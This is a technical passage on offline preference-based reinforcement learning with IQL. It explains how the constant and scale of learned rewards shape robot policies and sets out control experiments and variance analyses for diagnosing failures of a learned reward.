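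The zero point of the reward matters in tasks that can end early because IQL assigns no future value to a step that ends the episode. If the learned reward averages −0.2 per step while the hopper moves normally, hopping indefinitely is worth about −20 at a discount factor of 0.99, while an action that leads to a fall within ten steps is worth about −1.9. If the recordings contain both that action and a recovery from the same position, the action that leads to the fall receives nearly all the weight at $\beta = 3$. This can happen even if the reward model ranked every clip correctly.

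The robot arm from the earlier example shows the opposite problem. Its correct reward is 2 for lifting the cube and 0 for everything else, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an episode that ends at the lift. If the learned reward adds 0.5 to every step, lifting at once earns 2.5, but holding the cube and waiting forever earns 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so the arm never lifts it. Any constant above about 0.22 has this effect.

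Adding a constant to the reward can also hide a mistake in the reward model. The faulty reward that gave the 2 points to gripping made the arm grip and let go forever. Subtracting 1.5 from the reward at every step gives lifting at once a return of −1.5 and the endless cycle a return of about −5.5, so the arm lifts the cube even though the reward model still credits the wrong step.

This problem arose earlier in imitation learning. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) rewarded an agent for resembling a demonstrator, using a reward that was always positive. The paper warns that such an agent may walk around the goal without reaching it, and reports that training with these rewards was very unstable and usually failed. Its remedy was to subtract either a constant or the average reward of each training batch.

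### Loops with a positive total

Knox and colleagues (2023), in a paper on mistaking the advantage for a reward, analysed which learned rewards cause endless circling. The exact optimal advantage does not cause it, because its highest value in every state is 0. A fitted approximation might instead have a highest value of 0.3 in one state and −0.1 in another, and adding a constant to all its values leaves the fit to the labels unchanged.

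They define a loop as a sequence of steps that starts and ends in the same state. Without discounting, and if every action has a certain outcome, the best loop decides whether the agent ever finishes:

- If some loop has a positive total, repeating it earns an unlimited return, so the best policy under the learned reward never ends the episode.
- If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever costs an unlimited amount, so the best policy always ends it.

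Discounting weakens both effects. Whether either outcome is harmful depends on the task. A hopper's stride returns its body to nearly the same state, and a positive total reward per stride keeps it hopping. A positive total for such a cycle is harmful in a task that the agent should complete.

Knox and colleagues tested the prediction on 90 very small grids. Ending the episode was the right choice in 60, and circling forever was right in the other 30. They fitted advantages to simulated regret-based labels in 1,080 runs, varying the number of labels, the clip length and whether the labels contained noise. In each run, they compared a policy that planned ahead using the fitted advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest fitted advantage. Adding a constant to the advantages cannot affect the second policy because it changes the advantage of every action equally.

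The two policies performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which did better, and in the remaining two, both policies were close to optimal. The loop explanation fits the failures well, but failures were uncommon in these grids. The experiments also used exact planning on tables of values, whereas IQL could circle only where the recordings contain the steps of a loop.

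The proposed fix lets the labels determine the constant. When an episode ends partway through a clip, the experimenter fills the rest of the clip with steps in an "absorbing" state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. Suppose two clips are each three steps long, but the episode in one of them ends after the first step. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every ordinary step raises one partial return by $3c$ and the other by only $c$, which changes the predicted preference.

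In 30 larger grids, this padding moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, though not to 0 everywhere. The effect was larger with more labels. Policies learned with the advantages as rewards performed poorly without the padding and much better with it. Even so, according to the paper, an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains. An experimenter working with offline data would also have to add the padding to recordings that stop when the episode ends, and raters would have to judge clips that contain it.

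Knox and colleagues also tried subtracting the highest advantage in each state from the advantages of all actions there. That eliminated the difference between the two policies in the 90 small grids, but they advise against it because, if raters actually judge by partial return, subtracting a different number in each state can change which policy is best. Many experimenters avoid the problem by giving all episodes a fixed length. Knox and colleagues suggest that poor results with variable lengths may partly explain this practice.

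### Scale and IQL's inverse temperature

Multiply every reward by $k$. The discounted sums in Q grow by the same factor, and so does V, because the balance point between high and low Q-values moves with them. The advantage becomes $kA$, and the imitation weight in IQL's policy update becomes

$$\exp(\beta\cdot kA)=\exp\big((k\beta)\cdot A\big)$$

In IQL, doubling all rewards at $\beta = 3$ has the same effect as keeping them and setting $\beta = 6$, except that networks may learn larger targets more slowly. If two actions differ in advantage by 0.5, the better one gets 4.5 times the weight of the other before the doubling and 20 times after it. If the rewards instead shrink to a hundredth of their original size, the ratio is 1.015 and IQL imitates good and bad actions almost equally. The resulting policy would look as if the reward model had learned nothing, even if the reward model ranked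 every action correctly.

Unlike the constant, the scale affects the Bradley–Terry probabilities, but it reflects how consistently raters choose, which is unrelated to how selective the imitation should be. If raters prefer one kind of movement to another 88% of the time, the partial returns must differ by 2, or 0.02 per step in 100-step clips. Training on 64-step windows with the same labels, as Hejna and Sadigh did, raises the required gap to 0.031 per step. Without rescaling, this has the same effect on IQL as raising $\beta$ from 3 to 4.7.

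*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses a different preference formula that reverses the ambiguity. The probability of preferring a clip is its partial return divided by the sum of both clips' partial returns, which must be positive. Returns of 3 and 1 give a probability of 75%, and so do 6 and 2. Adding 2 to each return in the first pair gives 5 and 3, which lowers the probability to 62.5%. The labels therefore constrain the constant but leave the scale open, so the output layer has to set it.

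### Bounding, normalising and clipping

Most implementations copy $\beta$ from experiments with the true reward and adjust the learned rewards before training IQL. The table gives the reported settings for several of them and for the original IQL experiments. Besides the work by Choi and colleagues, it includes *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses only ten labelled pairs per task, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026). D4RL is the collection of offline datasets that includes the hopper and walker, and MetaWorld is a set of robot-arm tasks.

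| Source | Tasks | Treatment of the reward | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostrikov and colleagues | D4RL running robots, true reward | Divided by the range of returns | 3 |
| Choi and colleagues | Mainly MetaWorld | Bounded output, rescaled to 0–1 | 3 |
| *Video-Based Optimal Transport* | D4RL | Unbounded output | 3 |
| *Video-Based Optimal Transport* | MetaWorld | Bounded output | 10 |
| Zhou and Biyik | D4RL | Normalised, then clipped above 10 | 3 |

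A $\beta$ of 3 has a different effect in each row. The bounded networks end in a tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Choi and colleagues' own method adds 1 to keep the returns positive, so its rewards lie between 0 and 2. Both ranges have a width of 2. If the predictions span the full range, rescaling them to 0–1 halves all differences, so Choi and colleagues' $\beta$ of 3 is equivalent to 1.5 on the original predictions. A $\beta$ of 10 applied directly to tanh outputs would be more than six times as selective.

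Choi and colleagues explain that researchers usually bound the output to put several reward models on a similar scale before averaging them. The bound limits how much credit any one step can receive, which is reasonable for steady running but less so when a single moment, such as grasping an object, decides the comparison. Near the bounds, tanh also compresses differences between very good steps.

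**Dividing by the range of returns.** Kostrikov and colleagues divided each reward by the difference between the returns of the best and worst recordings. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) writes the convention out with an extra factor:

$$\tilde r = 1000\times\frac{r}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{worst}}}$$

For episodes of 1,000 steps, the best and worst recordings then differ in reward by an average of 1 per step. Leaving out the factor of 1,000 while keeping $\beta = 3$ would have the same effect as using $\beta = 0.003$. The method assumes that the recordings contain a meaningful spread of behaviour, because a narrow spread makes the divisor small and magnifies every error.

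Division leaves the sign of each reward unchanged, so it doesn't correct an arbitrary constant. The constant can also change the scale. Suppose the worst recording lasts 50 steps and has a predicted return of 10, while the best lasts 1,000 steps and has a return of 200. Adding 0.1 per step raises these returns to 15 and 300. The range grows from 190 to 285, and dividing by 285 instead of 190 makes all reward differences a third smaller.

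**Rescaling to a fixed range.** Choi and colleagues set the lowest predicted reward in the dataset to 0 and the highest to 1, which removes the arbitrary constant and scale. They rescaled the true reward in their control runs the same way. This method assumes that no recorded step is worse than the episode ending. That suits a hopper that should stay upright, but it can keep an arm from completing its task. The assumption makes no difference on MetaWorld, where episodes have a fixed length. The two most extreme predictions also determine the scale for the entire dataset. If nearly all predictions lie between −1 and 1 but one is 9, the range is 10 instead of 2, and the policy becomes a fifth as selective.

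*PROF* (2025), which trains IQL on reward code written by a language model, uses the same kind of rescaling but tunes the zero point and scale for some tasks to get better scores. The rewards range from −5 to 0 for two mazes and from 0 to 4 for a robot hand.

Clipping limits the influence of extreme predictions. Zhou and Biyik's rule assumes that a normalised reward above 10 is more likely to be an error than a rare success. If the reward model correctly gives a very large reward for reaching a goal, clipping removes part of the signal.

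Experimenters sometimes choose the constant deliberately. In the maze tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward, so the robot loses a point at each step until it reaches the goal. Suppose the episode ends at the goal, and one action leads there in 200 steps and another in 210. With the original rewards of 0 and 1, their values differ by 0.013 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the quicker action gets only 14% more weight at $\beta = 10$. After the subtraction, the values differ by 1.28, a hundred times as much, and the quicker action gets far more weight. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* multiplied the maze rewards by 1,000 without subtracting a constant, and suggests that this may explain its weaker results in the large mazes.

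These choices make P-IQL scores harder to compare between papers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) partly avoids this by reusing the normalisation functions and IQL settings of Kim and colleagues for its own method, for the Preference Transformer and for the true-reward runs.

### Penalising the size of implied rewards

The arbitrary constant causes a worse problem when training never fixes the reward. Hejna and Sadigh's Inverse Preference Learning has no separate reward model. It fits a Q-function directly to the labels, using the rearranged Bellman equation to calculate the reward the Q-function implies.

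Raising every implied reward by 0.1 leaves the preference loss unchanged but raises Q by 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The Q-values can therefore keep growing without settling. To prevent this, Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the average squared implied reward to the loss. Only this penalty depends on a constant shift in the rewards, and it is smallest when the shift makes the mean reward over the training data 0. The penalty also limits the scale of the rewards.

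They tested its importance by setting $\lambda$ to 0 on four datasets with human labels. The first two (the "medium-replay" datasets) record an agent that was still learning, and the other two record several human operators of differing skill. The scores are means over five seeds.

| Dataset | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.57 | 10.41 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 59.92 | 4.85 |
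| Robot arm, lifting a cube | 87.20 | 52.60 |
| Robot arm, moving a can | 57.6 | 13.8 |

Without the penalty, the standard deviation across seeds was only 2.3 on the hopper and 1.5 on the walker, so the method failed consistently. Hejna and Sadigh think exploding Q-values are the likely cause. The penalty's strength seems to matter much less than its presence, at least in a drawer-opening task where only large changes to $\lambda$ had much effect.

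The rewards in this ablation are implied by a Q-function that is still changing. P-IQL instead finishes training a separate reward model before relabelling the dataset, so the constant may be badly set but cannot drift while IQL trains. The fall from 73.57 to 10.41 therefore does not estimate how much P-IQL's performance would drop without a penalty on its reward model.

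## Testing whether the learned reward is what went wrong

A low P-IQL score can come from the reward model, IQL or the offline dataset. A high score is also hard to interpret, because on some datasets IQL does nearly as well when every reward is zero. Finding the cause requires control runs that change one thing at a time.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five offline learners, including IQL, on deliberately wrong rewards. They set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They used 15 D4RL datasets for the hopper, walker and HalfCheetah, and 15 robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld.

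The clearest case was ATAC, a learner that assigns low values to behaviour the recordings do not support. On recordings of a mediocre hopper, it scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with zero rewards and 91.5 with reversed ones. Plain imitation of the same recordings scored 53.3.

IQL's results were more mixed. The table gives its average scores over ten seeds. "Medium" recordings come from one partly trained policy, "replay" recordings come from an agent's training history, and half of the "expert" data comes from an expert. Before training on wrong rewards for the hopper and walker, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the robot falls, so the fair comparison is with the true reward after the same deletion.

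| Dataset | Plain imitation | True reward | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 53.6 | 109.2 | 77.9 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| Walker, replay | 19.3 | 57.7 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
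| Walker, expert | 103.0 | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 50.0 | – | 39.3 | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 35.9 | 43.7 | – | 36.1 | 35.3 | 18.1 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 67.9 | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |

With the falls deleted, runs with zero rewards outscored runs with true rewards on five of the six hopper and walker datasets. This is mostly because the deletion hurt the true-reward runs, whose score on the walker expert dataset fell from 111.0 to 28.0. Li and colleagues suspect that value learning became unstable once no step ended an episode.

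The tuning also improved the scores obtained with the wrong rewards. For each dataset and type of reward, the researchers tried two values of IQL's inverse temperature $\beta$, 0.3 and 3, along with two expectiles, and kept the combination with the best true score. They chose $\beta = 0.3$ on 12 of the 15 datasets with reversed rewards, compared with 5 with the true reward. Someone who keeps $\beta$ at 3 because the true score is unavailable gives the rewards more influence, and should expect less robustness than the table suggests.

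### Why a wrong reward can be harmless

Li and colleagues explain the good results by a combination of pessimism and favourable data. A pessimistic learner assumes that unfamiliar situations are bad, so it avoids actions that might lead there later. In effect, it maximises the wrong reward $\tilde r$ under a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

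The cost $c$ is 1 for state–action pairs that the data do not cover and 0 for all others, so the constraint allows only policies that never leave the covered pairs. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

Staying close to the recorded data helps only if the data have the right bias. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded trajectories that touched the lava ended immediately, while an agent that reached the key could stay there. A pessimistic planner gave the lowest value to trajectories that ended early, so it favoured long ones, which ended nearer the key. It reached the key with all three wrong rewards, although plain imitation failed. Hopper data have a similar bias, because trajectories that end early in a fall also cover little distance.

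The theorem has three main conditions. The recordings must cover everything the best policy would do, the learner must be pessimistic enough, and every policy that does well on the wrong reward while staying within the data must also be close to optimal on the true one. Diverse recordings tend to break the last condition because they contain many ways to survive, some of them poor. This fits the low scores on the replay datasets. HalfCheetah cannot fall, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so survival does not indicate quality. Training on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation.

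The proofs cover several pessimistic learners but not IQL, for which imitation offers a simpler explanation. If every reward is zero, $Q = V = 0$ minimises both of IQL's value losses. All advantages are then zero, so every recorded action has a weight of $e^0 = 1$ and the policy update becomes imitation. The scores of 53.1 and 53.3 on the medium hopper dataset fit this explanation well. On the hopper replay data, however, zero-reward IQL scored 16.5 and imitation scored 26.7. Trained networks do not reach exactly zero everywhere, and the exponential weights can magnify the remaining errors.

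Shin and colleagues found a similar pattern with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which also imitates recorded actions in proportion to an exponential of their advantage. They replaced the rewards with zeros or with the dataset's average reward. On the medium hopper data, the average return was 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average reward and 964 with zeros. In a small maze, the score was 104 with the true reward, 57 with the average reward and 55 with zeros. The maze data records movement between random points, so imitating it does not lead to any particular goal.

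The constant may have helped the hopper because a positive reward at every step leads AWR to favour longer recordings. With only three seeds, though, the small differences on the hopper could be noise.

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, the best-performing query method that Shin and colleagues tested scored 93.6 on the medium hopper data. The constant-reward control scores 104 and the zero-reward control scores 83. Because the constant reward carries no information about individual steps and still did at least as well as the learned reward, a score of 93.6 is not enough to show that the reward model learned the task.

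### The control runs

Four runs on the same recordings narrow down the cause of a bad result:

- **IQL with the true reward** measures what the learner can achieve with these data.
- **IQL with the learned reward** is the method under test.
- **IQL with zero rewards** measures what the data and learner achieve without any reward information.
- **Plain imitation** leaves out the value functions altogether.

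If IQL fails with the true reward, a better reward model is unlikely to be enough. If it succeeds with the true reward but fails with the learned one, the problem is in the relabelled rewards, which depend on their zero point and scale as well as the reward model's predictions. If IQL trained with every reward set to zero scores far below plain imitation, that suggests noise in value learning.

Everything apart from the reward should stay the same across runs, including the treatment of steps that end an episode. The zero-reward run, however, has to skip dividing rewards by the range of returns, because that range is zero. In the maze tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues subtract 1 from every reward, so a reward of zero becomes −1 and encourages the agent to finish early. Where episodes can end early, it is therefore worth adding a run in which every reward equals the average learned reward. If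 that run performs as well as the one with the learned reward, the constant alone may explain the success.

Another control is to shuffle the learned rewards among the steps of the dataset, which keeps their average and spread but removes their connection with behaviour. If IQL does just as well on the shuffled rewards, the reward model's scores for individual steps made no measurable contribution.

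The results depend on the dataset as well as the task. In the MetaWorld data that Li and colleagues used, IQL closed a box in 58% of attempts with the true reward and 54% with every reward set to zero. With Choi and colleagues' data for the same task, the rates were 93.4% and 0.5%. Li and colleagues had recorded a competent scripted policy, with and without added noise. Choi and colleagues had recorded an agent's training from the start until it succeeded about half of the time, so most of the behavior available to imitate was poor. Choi and colleagues collected their datasets specifically to make the reward matter.

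For each of their 12 tasks, Zhou and Biyik (2026) reported scores for policies trained on the true reward, a zero reward, and learned rewards. On most tasks, the true-reward score was an upper bound and the zero-reward score was a lower bound.

A real application has no true reward to train on. The experimenter can still train zero-reward and imitation policies, run all the policies if that is safe, and ask raters to compare the results without knowing which is which. If raters cannot tell the P-IQL policy from the imitation policy, the labels have not noticeably improved its behaviour.

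### A recovery score

The control runs can be combined into one number. Let $L$, $T$ and $Z$ be IQL's average true scores after training on the learned, true and zero rewards. The recovery score is

$$R = \frac{L-Z}{T-Z}$$

A score of 0 means that the learned reward was no more useful than zeros, and 1 means that it was as useful as the true reward. For turning a dial, Choi and colleagues reported success rates of 75.4% with the true reward, 16.1% with zeros and 50.2% with P-IQL trained on 500 labels. The learned reward therefore recovered

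$$R = \frac{50.2-16.1}{75.4-16.1} = 0.58$$

of the available improvement. In a task where the arm sweeps an object into a hole, P-IQL succeeded in 24.8% of attempts. That might look like partial learning, but IQL with zero rewards succeeded in 24.7%, so the recovery score is 0.00.

Recovery can also help identify the kind of error. On a button-pressing task, recovery was −0.03 with 500 labels and did not improve with twice as many. Training the reward model on the same 500 labels for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 raised recovery to 0.27 and the success rate from 9.6% to 32.9%. Some of the original failure was therefore due to underfitting, which an experimenter could easily have mistaken for a wrong preference model. The remaining gap could have several causes.

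The score is unreliable when the denominator is small. If the three averages have independent standard errors $e_L$, $e_T$ and $e_Z$, the standard error of $R$ is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{e_L^2+R^2e_T^2+(1-R)^2e_Z^2}}{T-Z}$$

If each average has a standard error of 3 points, a recovery of 0.58 has a standard error of 0.06 when the denominator, $T-Z$, is 59, as in the dial task. When the denominator is 4, the standard error is 0.92 and the score is useless. A sensible rule is to report $R$ only when $T-Z$ is at least five times its own standard error and large enough to matter in practice. Otherwise the raw scores are more informative.

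The denominator of $R$ is small when the recordings are very good or very bad. Imitating an expert already gives an expert score, so rewards can add little. In experiments by Li and colleagues on recordings of a hopper acting at random, IQL scored only 7.7 with the true reward and 5.0 with every reward set to zero. On the medium hopper data with falls deleted, the denominator is negative (43.0 − 53.1 = −10.1), so a learned reward that improved the policy would lower $R$.

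Recovery can exceed 1 by chance, or because a learned reward can be easier to optimise than the true one, as the earlier results on advantages suggest.

Shin and colleagues used a related ratio to choose datasets before testing any learned reward. It compares the true-reward score with the best result from zero rewards, constant rewards or a random policy. They set a threshold of 20% and selected five of 17 datasets. Li and colleagues proposed a measure that uses the worst of the three wrong rewards instead. If $J^*$ is the best possible return and $J_{\min}$ the lowest return from zero, random or reversed rewards, their estimate of how much the data favour good behaviour is

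$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-J_{\min},\,0\}}$$

If the best return is 100, the value is 10 when the worst result under a wrong reward is 90, and 2 when that result is 50. When the value is high, a good score on the dataset is only weak evidence that the reward is correct.

### Crossing the seeds

When experimenters retrain both the reward model and the policy in every run, they cannot tell from the scores which stage caused the variation. They can instead train several reward models on the same labels, save them, and run IQL on each with the same set of IQL seeds. The scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

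| Reward model | IQL seed 1 | IQL seed 2 | IQL seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 41 | 45 | 40 | 42 |
| C | 66 | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| D | 58 | 62 | 60 | 60 |

In the full table, scores within a row differ by at most 5 points, while the row averages range from 42 to 70, which suggests that most of the variation comes from the reward models. An experimenter who ran only A with seed 1, B with seed 2 and C with seed 3 would see 72, 45 and 67, and might mistakenly conclude that IQL is unstable.

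The variance within each row, averaged over the four rows, is 5.5. The variance of the row averages is 162.7, but an estimated 5.5 / 3 = 1.8 of that comes from IQL, because each row average is based on only three runs. The remaining 160.9 is the estimated variance due to the reward model, which is about 97% of the variance expected when both stages are retrained (160.9 / (160.9 + 5.5) = 0.97).

Four reward models give only a rough estimate of the variation between reward models. If their effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the row averages runs from about 7 to 48. With a budget of 12 runs, six reward models with two IQL seeds each would give a better estimate than four with three seeds each.

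If the rows have similar averages but the scores within each row vary widely, IQL is the likelier source of the variation. Running IQL with the true reward can show whether its scores vary as much. A third pattern is a single row with scores such as 70, 20 and 72, where the reward model may leave two important actions nearly tied.

Differences between rows do not show why the reward models differ. All four used the same labels, so their disagreement means that the labels and training procedure did not determine a single reward. Repeating the experiment with new sets of labels also captures variation from estimation error. Misspecification may not appear as variance, so the average recovery score is a better indicator of it.

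### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Measuring preference accuracy takes less compute than any of these runs, but accuracy is only weakly related to policy quality. Several of Tien and colleagues' reward models produced poor policies despite held-out accuracy above 90%. Conversely, Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of learning a reward from 60 comparisons and found that the resulting models differed markedly in the probability they assigned to held-out preferences. After IQL training, however, the policies performed about equally well on average, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward.

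This may be because likelihood depends on how confident a reward model is as well as how it ranks clips. Normalising the rewards before running IQL, as Zhou and Biyik did, removes some differences in confidence.

The more dangerous gap, high accuracy with a bad policy, arises because a test set averages errors over the recordings while a policy may spend its time elsewhere. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute reward error over the recordings. Suppose that neither the best policy nor the policy trained on the learned reward visits any state–action pair more than $C$ times as often as the recordings do. Each policy's average error per step is then at most $C\varepsilon$, and its return is wrong by at most $C\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the trained policy is optimal for the learned reward, the true return it loses is at most

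$$\frac{2C\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor of 2 is there because the learned reward may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the trained policy's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum return is 100, and with $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the loss is at most 2.

Now suppose that one bad action makes up a thousandth of the recordings and has a true reward of 0 but a predicted reward of 1, while all other predictions are correct. The average error is still 0.001, but a policy that repeats this action forever collects no true reward. $C$ is now 1,000, and the bound is 200, which is too large to guarantee anything. A rarer bad action can cause the same failure at any smaller average error above zero.

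Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for a given task and data distribution, a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, the policy can still be bad under some realistic data distributions. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy.

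IQL imitates recorded actions, which limits this danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose reaching a state takes three specific choices in a row, and 10% of the recordings that get to each decision make the necessary choice. Only one recording in 1,000 reaches that state, but a policy that always makes those choices reaches it every time. The reward model's errors in that state hardly affect its held-out accuracy, but they can still determine the policy's return.

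A more demanding test is to train a new policy on the finished reward model. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In online methods, the reward model and the policy develop together, and the policy can perform well even if a new policy trained from scratch on the final reward model would fail. They found that the severity of these failures depends on the reward model's design and training data. P-IQL always trains its policy on a finished reward model, so each run is already a version of this test on one dataset. Relabelling a second dataset for the same task with the learned reward and running IQL on it would show whether the reward works beyond the first dataset.

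On a benchmark, the experimenter can also train one policy on the true reward and another on the learned reward, then score both policies under both reward functions. Tien and colleagues did this to rule out the policy learner as the cause. If the policy trained on the learned reward scores worse under both functions, IQL failed to find a policy that scores higher under the reward it was trained on, and the learner or the data's coverage needs attention first.

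### From symptom to likely cause

More than one of these patterns can appear in the same experiment.

| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| IQL fails with the true reward too | Poor recordings, unsuitable settings or unstable value learning | Compare with plain imitation and retune IQL on the true reward |
| IQL fails only with the learned reward | Wrong predictions, or a wrong zero point or scale | Compare predicted and true rewards step by step, then vary the constant and scale |
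| Scores vary with the reward-model seed | Labels that leave the reward open, or a badly chosen training length | Train for longer or shorter, then add labels on clips where the models disagree |
| Scores vary with the IQL seed | Nearly tied actions or unstable value learning | Repeat the seeds with the true reward and try a lower $\beta$ |
| Every reward-model seed fails in the same way | Misspecification, or a gap in the labels that all the models share | Add missing inputs, change the preference model or compare new kinds of clips |
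| Zero rewards do as well as the true reward | Recordings that make the reward unimportant | Use a more varied dataset |

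## How much results vary between seeds and between tasks

Hejna and Sadigh's results table only weakly supports their 2023 claim that a learned reward makes IQL unreliable. As evidence for the cascade of errors described earlier, they compared P-IQL with their method, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which has no separate reward model. IPL's scores varied a little over half as much between seeds, but a 2024 study on harder datasets found the opposite ordering.

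### The comparison behind the claim

Hejna and Sadigh used eight datasets with the human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected. Four contain data from the hopper and walker, and four contain recordings of people steering a robot arm to lift a cube or move a can. Hejna and Sadigh trained P-IQL and IPL with five seeds each and reported the score at the end of training. The columns for the true reward and for an older implementation of P-IQL come from Kim and colleagues, who used eight seeds. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across seeds, hereafter "the deviation".

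| Dataset | True reward | P-IQL, older | P-IQL, 2023 | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 83.1 ± 15.8 | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 73.6 ± 6.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 73.6 ± 41.5 | 57.8 ± 23.7 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.5 ± 10.1 |
| Walker, replay | 73.1 ± 8.1 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 5.1 |
| Walker, expert | 107.8 ± 2.2 | 108.3 ± 3.9 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.5 ± 0.6 |
| Cube, skilled operators | 96.8 ± 1.8 | 84.8 ± 6.2 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 97.6 ± 2.9 |
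| Cube, mixed operators | 86.8 ± 2.8 | 91.0 ± 2.8 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 5.3 |
| Can, skilled operators | 74.5 ± 6.8 | 68.0 ± 9.1 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 |
| Can, mixed operators | 56.3 ± 8.8 | 47.5 ± 3.5 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 |
| **Average deviation** | 10.95 | 10.2 | 8.23 | 4.8 |

On these datasets, replacing the true reward with a learned one did not make IQL's scores noticeably more variable. IQL varied more with the true reward, but it should have varied less if the learned reward were the source of the variation. The fairest comparison is between the first two columns, which come from the same research group and use the same number of seeds. Their average deviations are 10.95 and 10.2.

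The gap in average deviation between P-IQL and IPL comes from a single dataset, hopper replay. Without it, the averages are 4.4 for P-IQL and 4.5 for IPL. Across all eight datasets, the median deviation is about 5 for both. IPL had the smaller deviation on five datasets and P-IQL on three, which is close to what chance would produce.

On the hopper, the older implementation's eight scores average 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3. Hopper scores hardly ever fall below 0, so one score must be roughly 90 and the others close to 0, meaning that one run learned to hop and seven failed. The 2023 figures fit the same pattern, since four runs near 88 and one near 0 would produce them, although other combinations would too.

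If that is right, the difference between 8.23 and 4.8 is due to one failed run. If both methods are equally likely to fail and one of their ten runs does, there is an even chance that it is a P-IQL run.

The failures were real, but P-IQL's implementation affected its results on this dataset more than the seed did. The older version and the 2023 version used the same labels, yet their averages differ by 59 points, more than any deviation in the table.

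Five runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Two methods' standard deviations differ significantly at the 5% level only if one is at least about 3.1 times the other. Only the hopper replay dataset shows a difference that large, and its scores are probably far from normal. Reliably detecting a twofold difference on one dataset would take roughly 17 seeds per method.

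Every run also used the same human labels, so these figures miss part of the estimation error.

IPL's implied reward keeps changing while the policy trains, and Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that learning is sometimes less stable than with a fixed reward. The deviations don't capture this instability. On the hopper replay data, IPL scored higher partway through training than at the end.

### Changing the number of labels

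In a second experiment, Hejna and Sadigh trained both methods on five MetaWorld robot-arm tasks with 500 to 4,000 comparisons. A scripted teacher labelled the clips. The recordings mixed noisy expert behaviour, behaviour meant for other goals or other tasks, and random actions. The table gives success rates in percent over five seeds.

| Task | Method | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
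| Press button | P-IQL | 66.0 ± 8.0 | 49.3 ± 12.1 | 54.7 ± 26.8 | 78.3 ± 9.2 |
| | IPL | 53.3 ± 8.5 | 60.1 ± 12.8 | 70.2 ± 2.5 | 90.2 ± 6.5 |
| Open drawer | P-IQL | 65.9 ± 9.9 | 87.2 ± 5.2 | 89.7 ± 6.4 | 94.6 ± 3.9 |
| | IPL | 62.1 ± 4.8 | 78.7 ± 12.4 | 89.5 ± 5.0 | 96.6 ± 1.3 |
| Sweep into hole | P-IQL | 33.0 ± 5.7 | 46.2 ± 6.0 | 63.2 ± 13.7 | 70.8 ± 7.9 |
| | IPL | 34.5 ± 2.3 | 48.2 ± 7.2 | 58.8 ± 7.4 | 65.9 ± 6.7 |
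| Slide plate | P-IQL | 54.6 ± 5.3 | 57.2 ± 4.5 | 23.9 ± 18.8 | 55.2 ± 3.0 |
| | IPL | 52.9 ± 4.8 | 55.8 ± 2.2 | 55.4 ± 3.1 | 54.9 ± 2.8 |
| Assembly | P-IQL | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 1.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.6 ± 2.8 |
| | IPL | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 1.5 ± 1.5 | 1.7 ± 1.9 | 5.5 ± 5.2 |
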